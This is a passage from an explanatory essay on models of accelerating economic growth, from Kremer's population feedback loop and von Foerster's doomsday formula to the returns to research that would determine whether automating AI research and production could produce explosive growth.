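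dN/dt = cN²

where c is a constant. This is the loop equation with p equal to 2, so growth is hyperbolic.

Kremer then replaces his simple assumption about research with Jones's equation, in which ideas can get harder to find. If λ is 1 and s is the share of income that goes to the owners of land, the loop exponent works out as

p = 2 − sβ

With a land share of one-third and a β of 1, p is about 1.67. Kremer thinks the land share could be as low as a tenth once the model includes capital, which would raise p to 1.9. Growth stays hyperbolic as long as β is below 1/s, which is 3 for a land share of one-third and 10 for a land share of a tenth. So returns to research can diminish considerably while growth still accelerates, because each improvement in technology increases the number of people looking for the next one.

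Kremer's data fit this pattern well for several centuries. Between 1500 and 1960, world population rose about sevenfold, from 425 million to 3 billion, and its growth rate rose about eightfold, from 0.25 to 2 percent a year. Earlier centuries fit less well, and the Black Death and the Mongol invasions interrupted growth. His other test compares societies that had no contact with each other and so could not share technology. Those that started with more people grew faster in both technology and population, as the model predicts. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on fitting a single curve to world history.

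The loop broke when richer people began to have fewer children. Population responds slowly to better technology, so incomes rose above subsistence as progress sped up. At high incomes, birth rates fall as people get richer, and in Kremer's fuller model this eventually slows population growth. Jones describes a decline from four or five children per woman to three, then two, and now fewer than two in many places. In high-income countries, the average was 1.7 in 2015–2020, too low to keep a population stable without immigration.

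Technology and output kept growing after this change, but the gains raised living standards and no longer sped up population growth. This may be why twentieth-century growth was steady instead of explosive. Biology also limits how fast a human population can grow. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, but adds that this might not matter if machines could substitute for human labour.

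### A forecast for November 2026

The group that forecast an infinite population for 2026 had fitted almost the same curve three decades before Kremer, without the economics. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that this formula fitted them with a typical error of about 7 percent:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

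Here t is the year. The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026, with a statistical margin of 5.5 years either way. Von Foerster and his coauthors argued that people, unlike fruit flies, communicate and cooperate, so a larger population could be better at overcoming environmental dangers. They wanted to draw attention to the case for birth control, and Time reported that von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite.

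The forecast was far too high. The formula gave a world population of more than 200 billion for February 2026, but Selecciones (2026), citing United Nations data, put it at just over 8.3 billion.

For a long time, though, the forecast was too low. In 1990, there were 5.3 billion people, while the formula predicted about 5 billion. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still above the forecast in 1994. It fell below the forecast only around 2000. Growth had already been too slow in the 1980s, at 1.8 percent a year when the formula required about 2.4 percent, but population was so far above the forecast that it took years to fall below it.

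A hyperbola fitted nineteen centuries of data and did well for more than thirty years after publication. It then failed completely in the last quarter-century before the date at which it becomes infinite, the period in which it predicted most of the growth. The fit could not show how long higher output would keep leading to more births, and a hyperbola fitted to measurements of AI progress would have the same weakness.

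### A smooth curve or a few jumps

Growth over the very long run might also have accelerated in jumps. The economist Robin Hanson tested this in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), using estimates of world output that go back two million years. His best-fitting hyperbola missed the data by 10 percent on average and reached infinity in 2004. A combination of three exponentials missed by only 1.7 percent, though it had more adjustable parameters.

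In that version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it will double every 6.3 years once the shift to industry is complete. Another jump of similar size would make output double about every two weeks. This prediction extrapolates from two or three earlier transitions. Its timing is also vague, because if industry had brought only as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next jump would have come in 1976 or 1996.

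Hanson's model and Kremer's describe the same acceleration but differ on what happens between jumps. In Kremer's model, the growth rate should rise whenever population does, whereas in Hanson's it stays much the same for thousands of years until a new way of producing things takes over. If Hanson's model is right, a steady growth rate today would be little evidence about whether another jump is coming.

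### How good are the early figures?

The early data are too poor to settle this. Nobody measured world output before modern times, so Hanson used estimates by the economist Brad DeLong. One of the two methods in DeLong's *Estimating world GDP* (1998) assumes a constant relationship between population growth and income per person and uses it to work backwards from 1820. The early output figures are therefore largely derived from population figures, so Hanson's data are not independent of Kremer's.

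The population figures are uncertain too. For dates before 10,000 BC, Kremer relied on a single source from 1960, whose numbers Hanson describes as speculations. Hanson replaced them with estimates based partly on genetic evidence, which put the population at about half a million between 1 million BC and 500,000 BC. Kremer's figure for 1 million BC is 125,000. The genetic evidence did not rule out steady exponential growth for the whole period from 2 million BC to 10,000 BC.

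Even much later population estimates are uncertain. In Kremer's table, population growth appears to accelerate, from an average of 0.038 percent a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1 to 0.061 percent a year between then and 1500. But if the true population in the year 1 was 50 percent higher than the 170 million he lists, the two rates become 0.042 and 0.034 percent, which would mean growth slowed. Different authorities give similar estimates, but DeLong warns in a paper hosted by Equitable Growth that agreement does not make them correct.

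Erdil and Besiroglu, citing 2020 papers by Ben Garfinkel and David Roodman, accept that people can reasonably debate how well models of gradual acceleration fit the distant past. In the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, someone who had published a statistical model of this kind conceded that the data might be too bad for the mathematics to add much to a verbal debate. The overall acceleration is still clear, because population grew by about 0.0003 percent a year in early prehistory and by 2 percent a year in the 1960s, a difference far too large to be an error in the data. The uncertainty is about the path in between, which one would need to know to tell whether growth followed a hyperbola or a series of jumps.

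## How automated research can accelerate while ideas get harder to find

In Kremer's model, better technology fed more people, and more people improved technology faster, until rich families began to have fewer children. Automated AI research could restart such a loop without births, because more efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on its existing chips almost immediately. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that under full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would expand this workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

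### AI labour in the research equation

In Jones's research equation, progress depends on the number of researchers, L, and the level of technology, A:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Suppose that AI now does all AI research, and does it as well as people. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power that runs the AI researchers. The research workforce is then

L = C·A

so doubling either the chips or their efficiency doubles the number of researchers. Ord shows what happens when this replaces L in the research equation:

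dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, this is the loop equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates when p is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. Equivalently, the returns to research, r = λ/β, must be above 1. Harder ideas (a higher β) always weaken the loop, but they prevent acceleration only if β is at least as large as λ. Since λ is normally 1 or less, acceleration normally requires β to be below 1. With Jones's economy-wide β of 3, the process would slow quickly.

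The long-run growth formula from Jones's model, g = λn/β, helps explain the threshold. In this formula, technology grows r times as fast as the number of researchers. In the automated laboratory, the number of researchers grows exactly as fast as technology. If r is 1.5, no steady growth rate can satisfy both conditions. Technology tends to grow 1.5 times as fast as the workforce, which makes the workforce grow faster, which speeds up technological growth again.

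### Two worked cases

Suppose that λ is 0.6, so doubling the number of researchers raises their output by 52 percent. Suppose also that β is 0.4, so when A doubles, ideas get harder to find and a team of fixed size would make progress 24 percent more slowly. But the team has also doubled, so the growth rate rises by 15 percent overall. Each doubling of A therefore takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 years.

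If β is 0.8 instead, a fixed team would slow by 43 percent, which is too much for the new researchers to offset. Each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, and progress slows. The gap between the two cases widens over ten doublings:

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Loop exponent (p) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of the first four doublings (years) | 1, 0.87, 0.76, 0.66 | 1, 1.15, 1.32, 1.52 |
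| Gain in research output from 1,024 times as many researchers | 64-fold | 64-fold |
| Slowdown from harder ideas | 16-fold | 256-fold |
| Growth rate after ten doublings | 4 times the initial rate | a quarter of the initial rate |
| Time for all ten doublings | 5.8 years | 20 years |

Ideas get much harder to find even in the first case. The tenth doubling takes about 147 times as many researcher-years as the first, but the workforce is by then 512 times as large, so the doubling takes less than a third as long. With the same β and a fixed number of human researchers, each doubling would take 1.32 times as long as the last, and all ten would take about 47 years. Cotton-Barratt accused Thorstad's blog post of overlooking the possibility that each doubling can be harder than the last and still take less time.

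The second case is less reassuring than it looks because it assumes a fixed number of chips. If computing power grows at a steady rate n, the long-run growth rate of technology, A, is λn/(β−λ), or 3n with these numbers. If people did the research and their number grew at the same rate n, A would grow at only 0.75n. Automating research can therefore quadruple the long-run growth rate even when the feedback loop is too weak to accelerate by itself.

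Full automation would also cause a jump in the speed of progress at the start, whatever the value of r. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could already run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if AI systems reached that level at today's running costs. Such companies now employ thousands. With λ at 0.6, a workforce a thousand times larger would make progress about 63 times as fast, if nothing else held it up. In the second case, the growth rate would then take about 30 doublings to fall back to its pre-automation level. Whether progress speeds up after the jump depends on whether r is above 1, but the jump alone could be a large change.

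Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, with wide uncertainty. They conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but that the evidence is limited and the models are stylized.

### Solomonoff's version without diminishing returns

The speed explosion that Chalmers describes, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, is a simplified version of an older model. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two equations:

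dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is yearly spending on new machines. In the first equation, spending on machines adds artificial scientists to the community. In the second, x grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of scientists. Solomonoff set the constant a so that the human community alone would double x every four years. Once the machines match the human community, the doubling time of x falls to two years. Once they vastly outnumber it, dc/dt is nearly proportional to c², so each doubling of the community takes about half as long as the one before.

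If a year's spending initially buys machines equal to the whole human community, he calculates that the model reaches infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5 years, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget.

The second equation, like Romer's model, assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1) and that ideas never get harder to find (β = 0). In this simplified version, the infinite series of doublings takes twice as long as the first doubling. In the first worked case, which allows for both kinds of diminishing returns, it takes 7.7 times as long as the first doubling.

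Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations would break down. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. Until then, its price had kept falling only through successive, radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He still thought the scientific community could very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

### Is a copy worth as much as a colleague?

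Under the equation L = C·A, a thousand copies of one AI system count as a thousand researchers. In the comments under *Rebooting the Singularity*, a critic objected that human researchers bring different ideas, training and backgrounds, while copies of an AI are identical. The critic doubted that running five instances of ChatGPT would make the ideas for a research project five times as good, and added that OpenAI's own results show accuracy rising only linearly when computing rises exponentially.

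Kirk-Giannini replied that accuracy on a single task is the wrong comparison, because copies of an AI researcher would work on many tasks in parallel. He imagined a machine that could duplicate Ava, a talented researcher at a leading company. Her copies would start with the same ideas and background, but could retrain and think of new ideas. A company that hired people instead would draw on a limited pool of talent, so its later recruits would on average be worse than Ava. The critic accepted that a couple of extra Avas might be worth roughly as much as a couple of extra researchers, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to become "a literal groupthink factory".

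Neither side had data on this, but the equation shows how much they would have to disagree for it to matter. Suppose that a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises the effective amount of research labour by only s percent. The loop exponent becomes

p = 1 + sλ − β

In the first worked case, growth still accelerates as long as s is above two-thirds, which means that doubling the number of copies has to be worth at least 59 percent more researchers. If it were worth only 40 percent more, progress would slow. Including s risks counting the same problem twice, though, because λ already allows for duplicated work. The worry about clones is that their λ would be lower than the one economists estimate from human researchers.

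Companies could also use efficiency gains to run each AI researcher faster or give each one more computing power. A researcher who works twice as fast does not duplicate a colleague's work. In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff argued that multiplying a machine's capacity by n would multiply its scientific output by much more than n. He reasoned that human scientists share ideas mainly through speech, which carries little information, while all parts of one large machine could have rapid access to each other. If he was right, s could be above 1. The accuracy results that the critic mentioned are evidence against this, at least for current systems on a single task.

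### More efficient or more able?

In the basic derivation, progress increases the number of AI researchers but not their intelligence. Real progress increases both, so modellers need a way to combine gains in ability with gains in efficiency. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, count an improvement as one doubling of software if it helps AI research as much as doubling running efficiency would. This raises r, because the same research effort yields greater ability as well as greater efficiency.

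Somebody still has to judge how many old systems a better one is worth. That may be possible for routine programming, but there may be no sensible answer if the new system has an insight that no number of old ones would have reached.

Efficiency could also accelerate without a similar acceleration in most abilities. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic value. Only the narrow abilities feed back into research, so the condition for accelerating efficiency does not include the broad ones. For example, existing methods might be enough to surpass people at optimizing algorithms, while a lack of data holds AI back in other practical work. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration could plausibly cover coding and many parts of mathematics,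 where answers are easier to check, and spread unevenly beyond them.

### When people still do part of the research

AI systems do not yet do all AI research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its systems completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

Better software enlarges the AI part of the workforce but leaves the number of people unchanged. The equation with s also applies here, because a 1 percent improvement in AI raises total research effort by less than 1 percent when people still contribute. Growth accelerates if sλ is greater than β, or equivalently if s is greater than 1/r. So s has to exceed 83 percent if r is 1.2, 67 percent if r is 1.5, and 53 percent if r is 1.9. If r is below 1, even full automation isn't enough. Anthropic's 26 percent is a share of the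 work done, which may differ from s, so it doesn't show directly how far the company is from the threshold.

In practice, s would change over time. It rises as AI takes over more tasks, which can speed up progress for a while even if r is below 1. It can also fall if the tasks left to people become bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues expect the uneven usefulness of AI to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Some improvements also have low limits. If a program uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency, perfecting it can at most double its speed.

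Their general test for acceleration is to take each route by which better software leads to further improvement, multiply the strengths of the links along it, and add up the products. Growth accelerates if the total is above 1. In the fully automated case, existing software contributes 1 − β through its direct effect on further discoveries and λ through AI labour, which gives the same condition as before.

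To apply the test to current systems, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that for the loop to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From reported gains among engineers at AI companies, they roughly estimate that each point has added about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents. That was still too low when they wrote in September 2026, though they found ample evidence that the figure was rising. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

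Computing power for experiments could be another bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider the case where research labour cannot easily replace computing power (σ below 1). They find that software improvements alone can then cause an explosion only if β is below 0, and that a fixed number of human researchers could also cause one under that condition.

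### Software, chip technology and chip production

The derivation holds computing power fixed, but AI could also design better chips and eventually build them. Davidson and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Forethought, consider three loops and estimate the chance that each one could sustain accelerating progress by itself once AI does all the work. They describe their paper as a rough research note, and the percentages are their own judgements:

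| Loop | What AI does | Their view of r | Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, training methods and data | Around 1, possibly slightly higher | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways of making them | Comfortably above 1 | About 65% |
| Chip production | Builds more chips, using robots | Robustly above 1 | About 80% |

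Their estimate of r for chip technology depends on many judgements. They start from a past r of about 5 and reduce it to 3, assuming that thinking makes up about 60 percent of the inputs to chip research. They double this to 6 because better chips also allow companies to train more capable models, then reduce it to about 4 because the easiest improvements will run out. They reduce it further, by an unspecified amount, because experts believe that current chip technology is approaching its limits. An r anywhere near 4 would be far above the threshold, so a probability of only 65 percent implies considerable doubt about the estimate.

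The argument about chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chip factories, which gives an r of about 1. If the robots also help improve robot technology, r rises above 1, unless scarce raw materials lower it again.

Davidson and colleagues add the values of r when several loops run together. Software with an r of 0.75, as in the second worked case, would accelerate if chips contributed more than 0.25. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and about 90 percent for all three loops. They consider the overall likelihood lower because these figures leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

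The loops also run at very different speeds. A company can use improved software in its research almost immediately, while new chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. Davidson and colleagues consider the chip production loop the most likely to accelerate and are evenly divided on the software loop, but chip production would probably take much longer to get going.

The three loops do not succeed or fail independently. If greater intelligence helps very little, perhaps because experiments and other physical work limit how fast research can go, all three become weaker. Davidson and colleagues therefore think that very fast acceleration and no acceleration are both more plausible than they would be if the loops were independent.

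## How reinvested output strengthens the feedback

A company can get more AI workers by making its software more efficient or by buying more chips and robots. If the new machines do work that people used to do, output rises, and the extra output pays for more machines. This second loop runs through the whole economy and can work without new ideas.

Human labour provides no such loop today. An economy that doubles its output can buy twice as many machines but not twice as many workers, and in rich countries higher incomes have coincided with fewer births. Because the workforce hardly grows, adding machines brings diminishing returns, as in Solow's model. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that sustained growth has required technology that makes workers more productive, which has improved by about 2 percent a year in rich countries. Machines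 that could replace the workers would remove this limit, because doubling the machines would then double output.

### Machines that do all the production

Aghion and colleagues start with an economy in which machines perform every task in producing goods and services. Output is then

Y = AK

where K is the stock of machines and A is the amount that each unit of machinery produces in a year. Suppose the economy invests a share s of its output, and a share d of its machines wears out each year. The stock of machines then grows at sA − d. If technology improves at rate g, output grows at

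g + sA − d

For example, suppose a machine worth $100 produces $50 of output a year, so A is 0.5. The economy invests 20 percent of its output, 5 percent of the machines wear out each year, and technology improves by 2 percent a year. Output initially grows by 7 percent a year. After 35 years, A has doubled and growth has risen to 17 percent a year. After 70 years, growth has reached 37 percent. If technology did not improve, growth would stay at 5 percent a year, which is ordinary exponential growth.

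In this example the growth rate eventually passes any limit, but output is finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, as it does under hyperbolic growth.

Trammell and Korinek show that under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration, even if people save less, and so invest less, as they get richer.

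The speed of this loop would depend on how much an AI worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as 30 percent a year or more, and ask how cheap AI workers would have to be to produce it without technological progress. In their model, an economy that invests 20 percent of its output would reach that rate if AI workers cost about $15,000 each. They estimate that matching a human brain would cost almost exactly that much, based on chip prices at the time and the assumption that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second.

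However, the assumption about the brain is very uncertain. If the true figure is ten times higher, an AI worker costs $150,000, and the economy would have to invest all its output to grow that fast. The estimate also leaves out robot bodies, and industrial robots for jobs such as welding cost around $100,000. But Erdil and Besiroglu expect the price of computing to keep falling, halving about every two and a half years.

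Full automation might arrive even if robots never got cheaper. Suppose a robot able to do any job cost $5 million. Nobody would buy one to replace a worker who earns $50,000 a year, but the purchase would pay for itself once technology had raised wages enough. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines can do all work at some price, rising wages will eventually make the machines profitable.

There was little sign of this in the data when they revised their review in September 2025. Machines and workers still complemented each other, and growth was not rising. They cite tests by the economist William Nordhaus and say that updating them to 2025 does not change the conclusions.

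### Machines that do only the research

Aghion and colleagues also consider an economy where machines do all the research while people still produce the goods. Better technology raises output, and part of the extra output goes to more research machines. With L workers, output is AL, so the stock of machines grows roughly in proportion to A. Trammell and Korinek put this into the research equation and get the same loop exponent as for the automated AI laboratory, 1 + λ − β, so growth is again hyperbolic only if r is above 1. Here, however, the research workforce grows because the economy can afford more machines.

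The relevant value of r is also different, because this loop depends on technology across the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek use a value of about one-third, based on estimates by Bloom and colleagues. That is far too low for an explosion, and too low even for exponential growth if the population is constant. If the population grows, automating research raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, or from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year when the population grows by 1 percent a year.

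They therefore find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. This is the reverse of what Good's argument suggests, since that argument depends on machines that design machines. But r could be higher in automated research, for instance because copying the best AI system avoids the fall in average ability that comes with hiring more people. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that r would be about three-fifths without this fall, which is still below 1.

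As in the automated laboratory, research effort could also jump at the start. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and this computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Even a temporary burst of research on that scale could lead to earlier development of the machines that automate production.

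Even a large supply of AI researchers might run short of information. People learn much of what they know about their work by doing it, and Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI progress may depend on data that only economic activity generates. If so, progress would depend on the growth of output as well as on the number of AI researchers. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models such an economy. In the model, accumulating data or machines alone produces only finite growth, but accumulating both makes output infinite at a finite date, because a larger economy generates more data and the data makes further investment more productive.

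Companies may also lose their reason to pay for research. A new product earns high profits until a better one replaces it, so if inventions arrive ever faster, each is profitable for less time. Aghion and colleagues model innovations that need one step by machines and another by people. As machines speed up their step, investing in the human step becomes less profitable, and in the extreme case growth tapers off. This objection applies to growth driven by private profit and has less force where governments pay for the research.

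### Automating part of both

An explosion does not require machines to do everything. In a third model by Aghion and colleagues, machines perform a share α of the work in production and a share ξ (the Greek letter xi) of the work in research, while the number of people stays fixed. Output is proportional to

A·K^α

and technology grows at a rate proportional to

K^ξ / A^β

Better technology now raises output twice, once directly and again through the additional machines that the economy can afford. If α is one-half, doubling A doubles output at first. The economy then buys more machines, which raise output further, and this continues until both machines and output have risen fourfold. In general, K ends up proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Substituting this into the growth rate of technology gives the loop exponent:

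p = 1 + ξ/(1−α) − β

Growth is therefore hyperbolic if ξ/(1−α) is greater than β. When machines do half of each kind of work, ξ/(1−α) is 1, so β has to be below 1. With Jones's economy-wide β of 3, machines would have to do more than three-quarters of each. Jones notes on a corrected copy that the last step of the published proof was wrong, but he credits Trammell with a correct proof, so the result stands.

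This calculation assumes that σ is exactly 1. If σ is lower, meaning that tasks substitute for each other less easily, Aghion and colleagues find that an explosion requires machines to do every task.

Erdil and Besiroglu reach the same condition by asking what happens when an economy doubles everything that money can buy, which now includes its workers. As in Romer's model, the copies can reuse existing designs, so any improvement in the designs makes output more than double. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. When machines do all the research, the condition for hyperbolic growth simplifies to

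r + α > 1

Here α is the percentage by which output rises when every input that investment can increase rises by 1 percent. With an r of 0.32, α has to be above 0.68. If copying the whole economy doubles output, α is 1, and any r above 0 is enough.

Research can have steeply diminishing returns while the economy as a whole has increasing returns. With an r of 0.32, doubling the level of technology requires cumulative research effort to grow about ninefold. Fully automated production can supply that effort because it doesn't limit the number of machines. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this a relatively strong argument, though they allow that growth may depend more on institutions than on the number of researchers. They think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

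### Land and other fixed factors

Land can't be duplicated, so if landowners receive 5 percent of income, doubling everything else raises output by about 93 percent, and α is 0.95. Trammell and Korinek use this as their main case because natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income today and that share is not rising appreciably.

If technology improves at a steady rate g, output in this economy eventually grows at g/(1−α), which is 20 times g. At today's capital share of one-third, it grows at 1.5 times g. With technology improving by 1 percent a year, automating production would raise growth from 1.5 percent to 20 percent. Land keeps growth exponential instead of super-exponential, but the rate is still more than ten times higher than without automation.

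If machines also do the research, growth accelerates again. The sum r + α is then 0.32 + 0.95 = 1.27, well above 1. Land's share of income would have to exceed 32 percent to prevent an explosion. This is Kremer's loop with machines in place of people, except that factories can produce machines much faster than families can raise children.

But land's share of income may not stay at 5 percent. If nothing can replace some natural resource, it becomes more valuable as machines become plentiful, and its owners eventually receive most of the income. Output then depends mainly on how efficiently the economy uses that resource. Trammell and Korinek find that if r is below 1, growth in such an economy eventually slows, even with production and research fully automated. They still expect a substantial period of acceleration first, because growth would not slow until the resource was scarce enough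 to take a much larger share of income.

Erdil and Besiroglu note that cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land. Even if output needed space in proportion to its size, it could grow more than sixtyfold before filling that land, which would take about 16 years at 30 percent a year.

They also make a rough estimate from history. Growth has sped up by about one and a half orders of magnitude since agriculture began, and one new bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped responding to output. From this they calculate a 40 percent chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up by a further order of magnitude. One past case is very little to base a probability on. After looking at land, energy and capital individually, they judge it unlikely that such limits would prevent explosive growth.

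### Several kinds of research at once

These models all treat technology as a single quantity, so progress in AI counts as progress in everything. Aghion and colleagues also examine a version that separates cognitive from physical tasks. In that version, an AI system improves itself until its cognitive ability is infinite, but the direct effect on output may be modest if production also needs physical work. Output explodes only if the AI can also speed up research into physical tasks and no law of nature prevents it.

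Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this approach to several research sectors that help one another. Software research allows a chip to run more AI workers, and hardware research provides better chips. Research in the rest of the economy raises output, which pays for more chips. The AI workers then return to all three kinds of research and to ordinary production. Growth becomes explosive, meaning super-exponential, if

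f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1−α) > 1

The symbols have the following meanings:

- f_Y is the share of people's work in producing goods and services that AI takes over.
- f_S, f_H and f_A are the corresponding shares in software research, hardware research and other research.
- r_S, r_H and r_A are the returns to research in those three fields.
- α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, so 1−α is the share that goes to labour.

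To see where the condition comes from, suppose the AI workforce grows by 1 percent. Once the economy has built the ordinary capital to go with the new workers, output is f_Y percent higher, which pays for f_Y percent more chips. Effort in software research rises by f_S percent, which eventually makes software f_S·r_S percent more efficient, so the existing chips can run f_S·r_S percent more AI workers. Better hardware works in the same way.

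Progress in other research raises output by f_A·r_A percent directly. Dividing this by 1−α adds the effect of reinvesting the extra output in ordinary capital. The sum of the four terms is the further growth in the AI workforce caused by the original 1 percent. If that sum is more than 1 percent, each round of the loop is bigger than the last.

Davidson and colleagues use past research data to set r_S at about 1, r_H at 5 and r_A at 0.32, with a labour share of 0.6. If AI takes over the same share of work everywhere, that share is multiplied by 1 + 1 + 5 + 0.53, or 7.53. Growth is then explosive once AI does more than about 13 percent of the work:

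| Where AI takes over work | Weight in the condition | Contribution when AI does 13.3% of the work everywhere | Share needed if AI works only there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | 1 | 0.13 | 100% |
| Software research | 1 | 0.13 | about 100% |
| Hardware research | 5 | 0.66 | 20% |
| Other research | 0.53 | 0.07 | not possible |
| Total | 7.53 | 1.00 | |

These figures agree with the simpler models. If AI does all the production and nothing else, the total is exactly 1, which gives exponential growth when technology stands still. If AI does all the research outside software and hardware, it contributes 0.53, so it must also take over 47 percent of people's work in production to bring the total to 1. Ordinary capital already accounts for 40 percent of production. Adding 47 percent of the remaining 60 percent brings the combined share of capital and AI to 68 percent, which is Erdil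 and Besiroglu's threshold.

Two-thirds of the total at the 13 percent threshold comes from hardware research, so the result depends heavily on r_H. Allowing for inputs other than thinking, as Davidson and colleagues did in their Forethought note, would lower r_H to 3. The threshold would then rise to 18 percent for automation everywhere and 33 percent for automation of hardware research alone. If chips are approaching physical limits and r_H falls to 1, AI would have to do 28 percent of the work everywhere.

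Even 28 percent may seem surprisingly low. It is this low mainly because the model again sets σ at 1, so the work that people still do never becomes a severe bottleneck. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues say that they consider such bottlenecks important. They find that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

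Below the threshold, the column also finds, the long-run growth rate of output doubles when AI does 8 percent of the work everywhere, so most of the automation needed for an explosion brings only a moderate acceleration. The effect then rises steeply, because each round of the loop feeds the next. If each round is half the size of the one before, the rounds add up to twice the original gain, and if each is nine-tenths the size, they add up to ten times the gain.

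### An explosion within six years?

Davidson and colleagues caution that just above the threshold, output could take many decades to become infinite. To estimate the timing, they run a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. In the simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in every other sector, and output becomes infinite within six years.

Fully automated software research contributes about 1 to the condition, which puts the economy right at the threshold. The 5 percent automation in other sectors adds 0.25 from hardware research, 0.05 from production and 0.03 from other research, for a total of 1.33. A modest amount of automation outside AI companies is therefore enough to turn a borderline feedback loop into a clearly explosive one.

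The six-year figure also depends on favourable assumptions. The simulation leaves out bottlenecks, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that its investment rates are unrealistic. A version in their appendix is slower. Investment matters a great deal because the stock of AI computing power, they say, has recently doubled every seven months, far faster than output has grown. Unless chips get cheaper just as quickly, keeping up this pace takes a rising share of the economy's output, which can continue only until growth speeds up or the money runs out.

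Investors might put in much more than they do now if they expected AI to make growth surge. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) draws this conclusion from GATE, a model of AI automation by the research group Epoch AI. Growth in the model also surges more easily than Potlogea and Ho had expected. But a model in which large investments pay off cannot show that companies will be able to finance them before the returns arrive.

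Korinek, who co-wrote the six-year simulation, has also worked on much less dramatic scenarios for the same decade. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers modest, substantial and extreme change between 2026 and 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030.

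## Measurements of how fast research productivity falls

The growth models' forecasts depend heavily on r, the returns to research. In a fully automated AI laboratory with a fixed number of chips, for example, progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Modellers have used values of about 0.32 for research in general, 1 for software and 5 for computer hardware. These figures come from a few studies of human research, and some are much more reliable than others.

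### Growth per researcher

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity by dividing a growth rate by the number of researchers producing it. If a thousand researchers raise crop yields by 2 percent a year, and a generation later the same growth takes ten thousand, research productivity has fallen tenfold.

Records often show how much money went into research, but not how many people worked on it. Bloom and colleagues therefore divided research spending by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. A company that spends $1 billion when that average is $100,000 counts as having 10,000 researchers. Less talented researchers count for less under this method, as long as companies pay them less.

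For the US economy as a whole, technology is measured by total factor productivity (TFP), which captures the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold, while TFP growth has fallen by a little less than half. Research productivity has therefore fallen 41-fold, or by about 5 percent a year. At that rate, the US has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

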